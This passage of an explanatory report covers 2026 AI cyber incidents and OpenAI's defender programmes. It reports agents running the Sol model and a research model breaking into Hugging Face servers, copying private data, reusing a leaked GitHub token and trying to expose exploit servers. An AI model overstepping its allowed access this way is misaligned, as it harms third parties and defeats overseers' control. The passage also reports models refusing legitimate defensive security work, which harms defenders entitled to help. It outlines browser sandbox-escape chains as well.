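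Agents then found a way to run commands on the servers. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of them, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI attributes most of this to the research model, which was about the same size as Sol and which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents running Sol did less, but they also broke in. One repeated the research model's exploit on a different server, ran code there and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Another Sol agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows.

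When OpenAI first disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it said a combination of models had driven the incident and named Sol first. Its August account gives Sol a much smaller role. The later account is probably more reliable, because it followed a month of investigation and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. But OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, because it sells Sol and doesn't sell the research model.

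Sol's main weakness in VulnLMP was deciding which leads to pursue. In the Hugging Face incident, other agents had already found and shared the promising leads, and Sol could then use an exploit against a real company's servers. The incident supports the concern that Sol is more dangerous when an expert or a better model chooses its targets, but it doesn't show that Sol could have found a way in by itself.

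The Sol agents ran with reduced safeguards and without the classifiers, instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the incident.

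That is plausible for an agent that strays from its task by accident. It is less reassuring about a deliberate attacker, who could use Sol through the API with their own software and instructions and would try to get past the classifiers. Without production safeguards, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of OpenAI's simulated tests based on the incident.

Sol also acted outside the intended limits in two cases during the UK AISI exercise that began on 25 July, again with its cyber classifiers off. In one, it registered accounts with outside internet services and reused a login token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Another company's agent had left the token in public view. In the other, OpenAI reported, Sol tried to make a server containing exploit code reachable from the public internet, but the setup didn't work. UK AISI had given the agents internet access without clearly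 telling them how they could use it.

The June reports described officials' fears of hostile governments, criminals and rogue insiders. These incidents show a different danger, which can arise when someone uses a capable model for an authorized test. They don't confirm the officials' fears, because none of those groups directed the agents.

### What defenders could and couldn't do

When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, American models' guardrails also hindered its work, so it analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Axios doesn't name the American models, so Sol may not have been among them. But the case shows that strict filters can hinder defenders, since records of an attack contain much the same commands and code as a request to carry one out.

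Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but it did not say how often the models refused legitimate work. On 10 August, OpenAI responded by expanding Daybreak, its programme for defenders, with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers Sol without the system-level filters, for work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models with special security training, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

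OpenAI tested how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A model can complete a request only if it agrees to it, so these scores measure willingness as well as skill. Willingness probably explains most of the gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. Under Daybreak Blue, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and on a test of finding zero-days. These results are too mixed for the two models to differ in skill by anything like 95 to 2.

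Removing the filters raised Sol's score by only half a percentage point, so Sol's trained refusals must account for nearly all the remaining failures. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Sol refused even under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. A security tester might need such a program to check a company's laptops, but a thief could use it to take over people's accounts.

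The test leaves out the everyday work for which OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue, so the 2.0% result doesn't mean that the model is nearly useless. However, defenders who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable may get little from it and have to apply for Daybreak Red.

Approved users could also lose access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person described losing Daybreak Blue through a technical fault that OpenAI had confirmed. OpenAI then asked for a new identity check and declared the person ineligible. Another user reported losing access on 19 August. A few complaints aren't enough to tell how common the problem was.

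OpenAI's strongest evidence of a benefit to defenders is the list of flaws it found with GPT-5.6-Cyber. One of the two V8 flaws, CVE-2026-15903, resembles the missing length check in the parcel tracker. V8 skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could read or overwrite memory past its end. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

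Google fixed that flaw. OpenAI also counted at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and, in an operating-system kernel, more than 400 that could give an attacker higher privileges. On 10 August, it was still working with others to disclose and repair all of these, so Google's fix was the only one it had confirmed.

Some of the other flaws may have been close to repair, and the announcement came soon after OpenAI finished training the model. But the tally fits the banks' experience with Mythos, which was that AI can find flaws much faster than people can fix them. OpenAI found these flaws with a specially trained model, so they are weaker evidence of what defenders achieved with Sol itself.

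### Astra and the defenders' head start

In June, OpenAI argued that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. Its next model, Astra, soon weakened that argument. On 7 August, six weeks after the preview opened, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. This time the company made the decision itself and told the government voluntarily, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

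The August announcement was a precaution, made before OpenAI had reached a rating. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a full attack. Opening a web page was enough to let the attack escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

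Sol had found no such chain in VulnLMP, and it later failed on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, which Astra solved. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have learned about the benchmark's older flaws during training. OpenAI therefore tested both models on 20 more recently disclosed V8 flaws. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than Sol, with far fewer output tokens, and used two zero-days it had discovered during the tests.

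In less than ten weeks, OpenAI thus went from a model that couldn't finish such an attack to one that could. Attackers didn't necessarily gain the advantage on 1 September, because that depends on who can use the model. At first, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced security work, and planned to add Daybreak Blue members later. It expected the safeguards to block more legitimate work than it wanted, so most defenders had to wait as well.

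The advantage is more likely to disappear when attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. UK AISI estimates that open models trail the leaders by four to seven months. Counting from Astra's release on 3 September, a similar open model would arrive between January and early April 2027. This projection is rough because the gap may differ for a jump as large as Astra's. A universal jailbreak or a stolen Daybreak account could give some attackers access sooner.

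OpenAI expects the change within months too. Its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warned of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread and sophisticated. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported on 27 August that more than 100 companies had signed the letter, including Anthropic and Google. Several of the signatories sell the AI tools that defenders would buy. The following week, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and other help for defenders.
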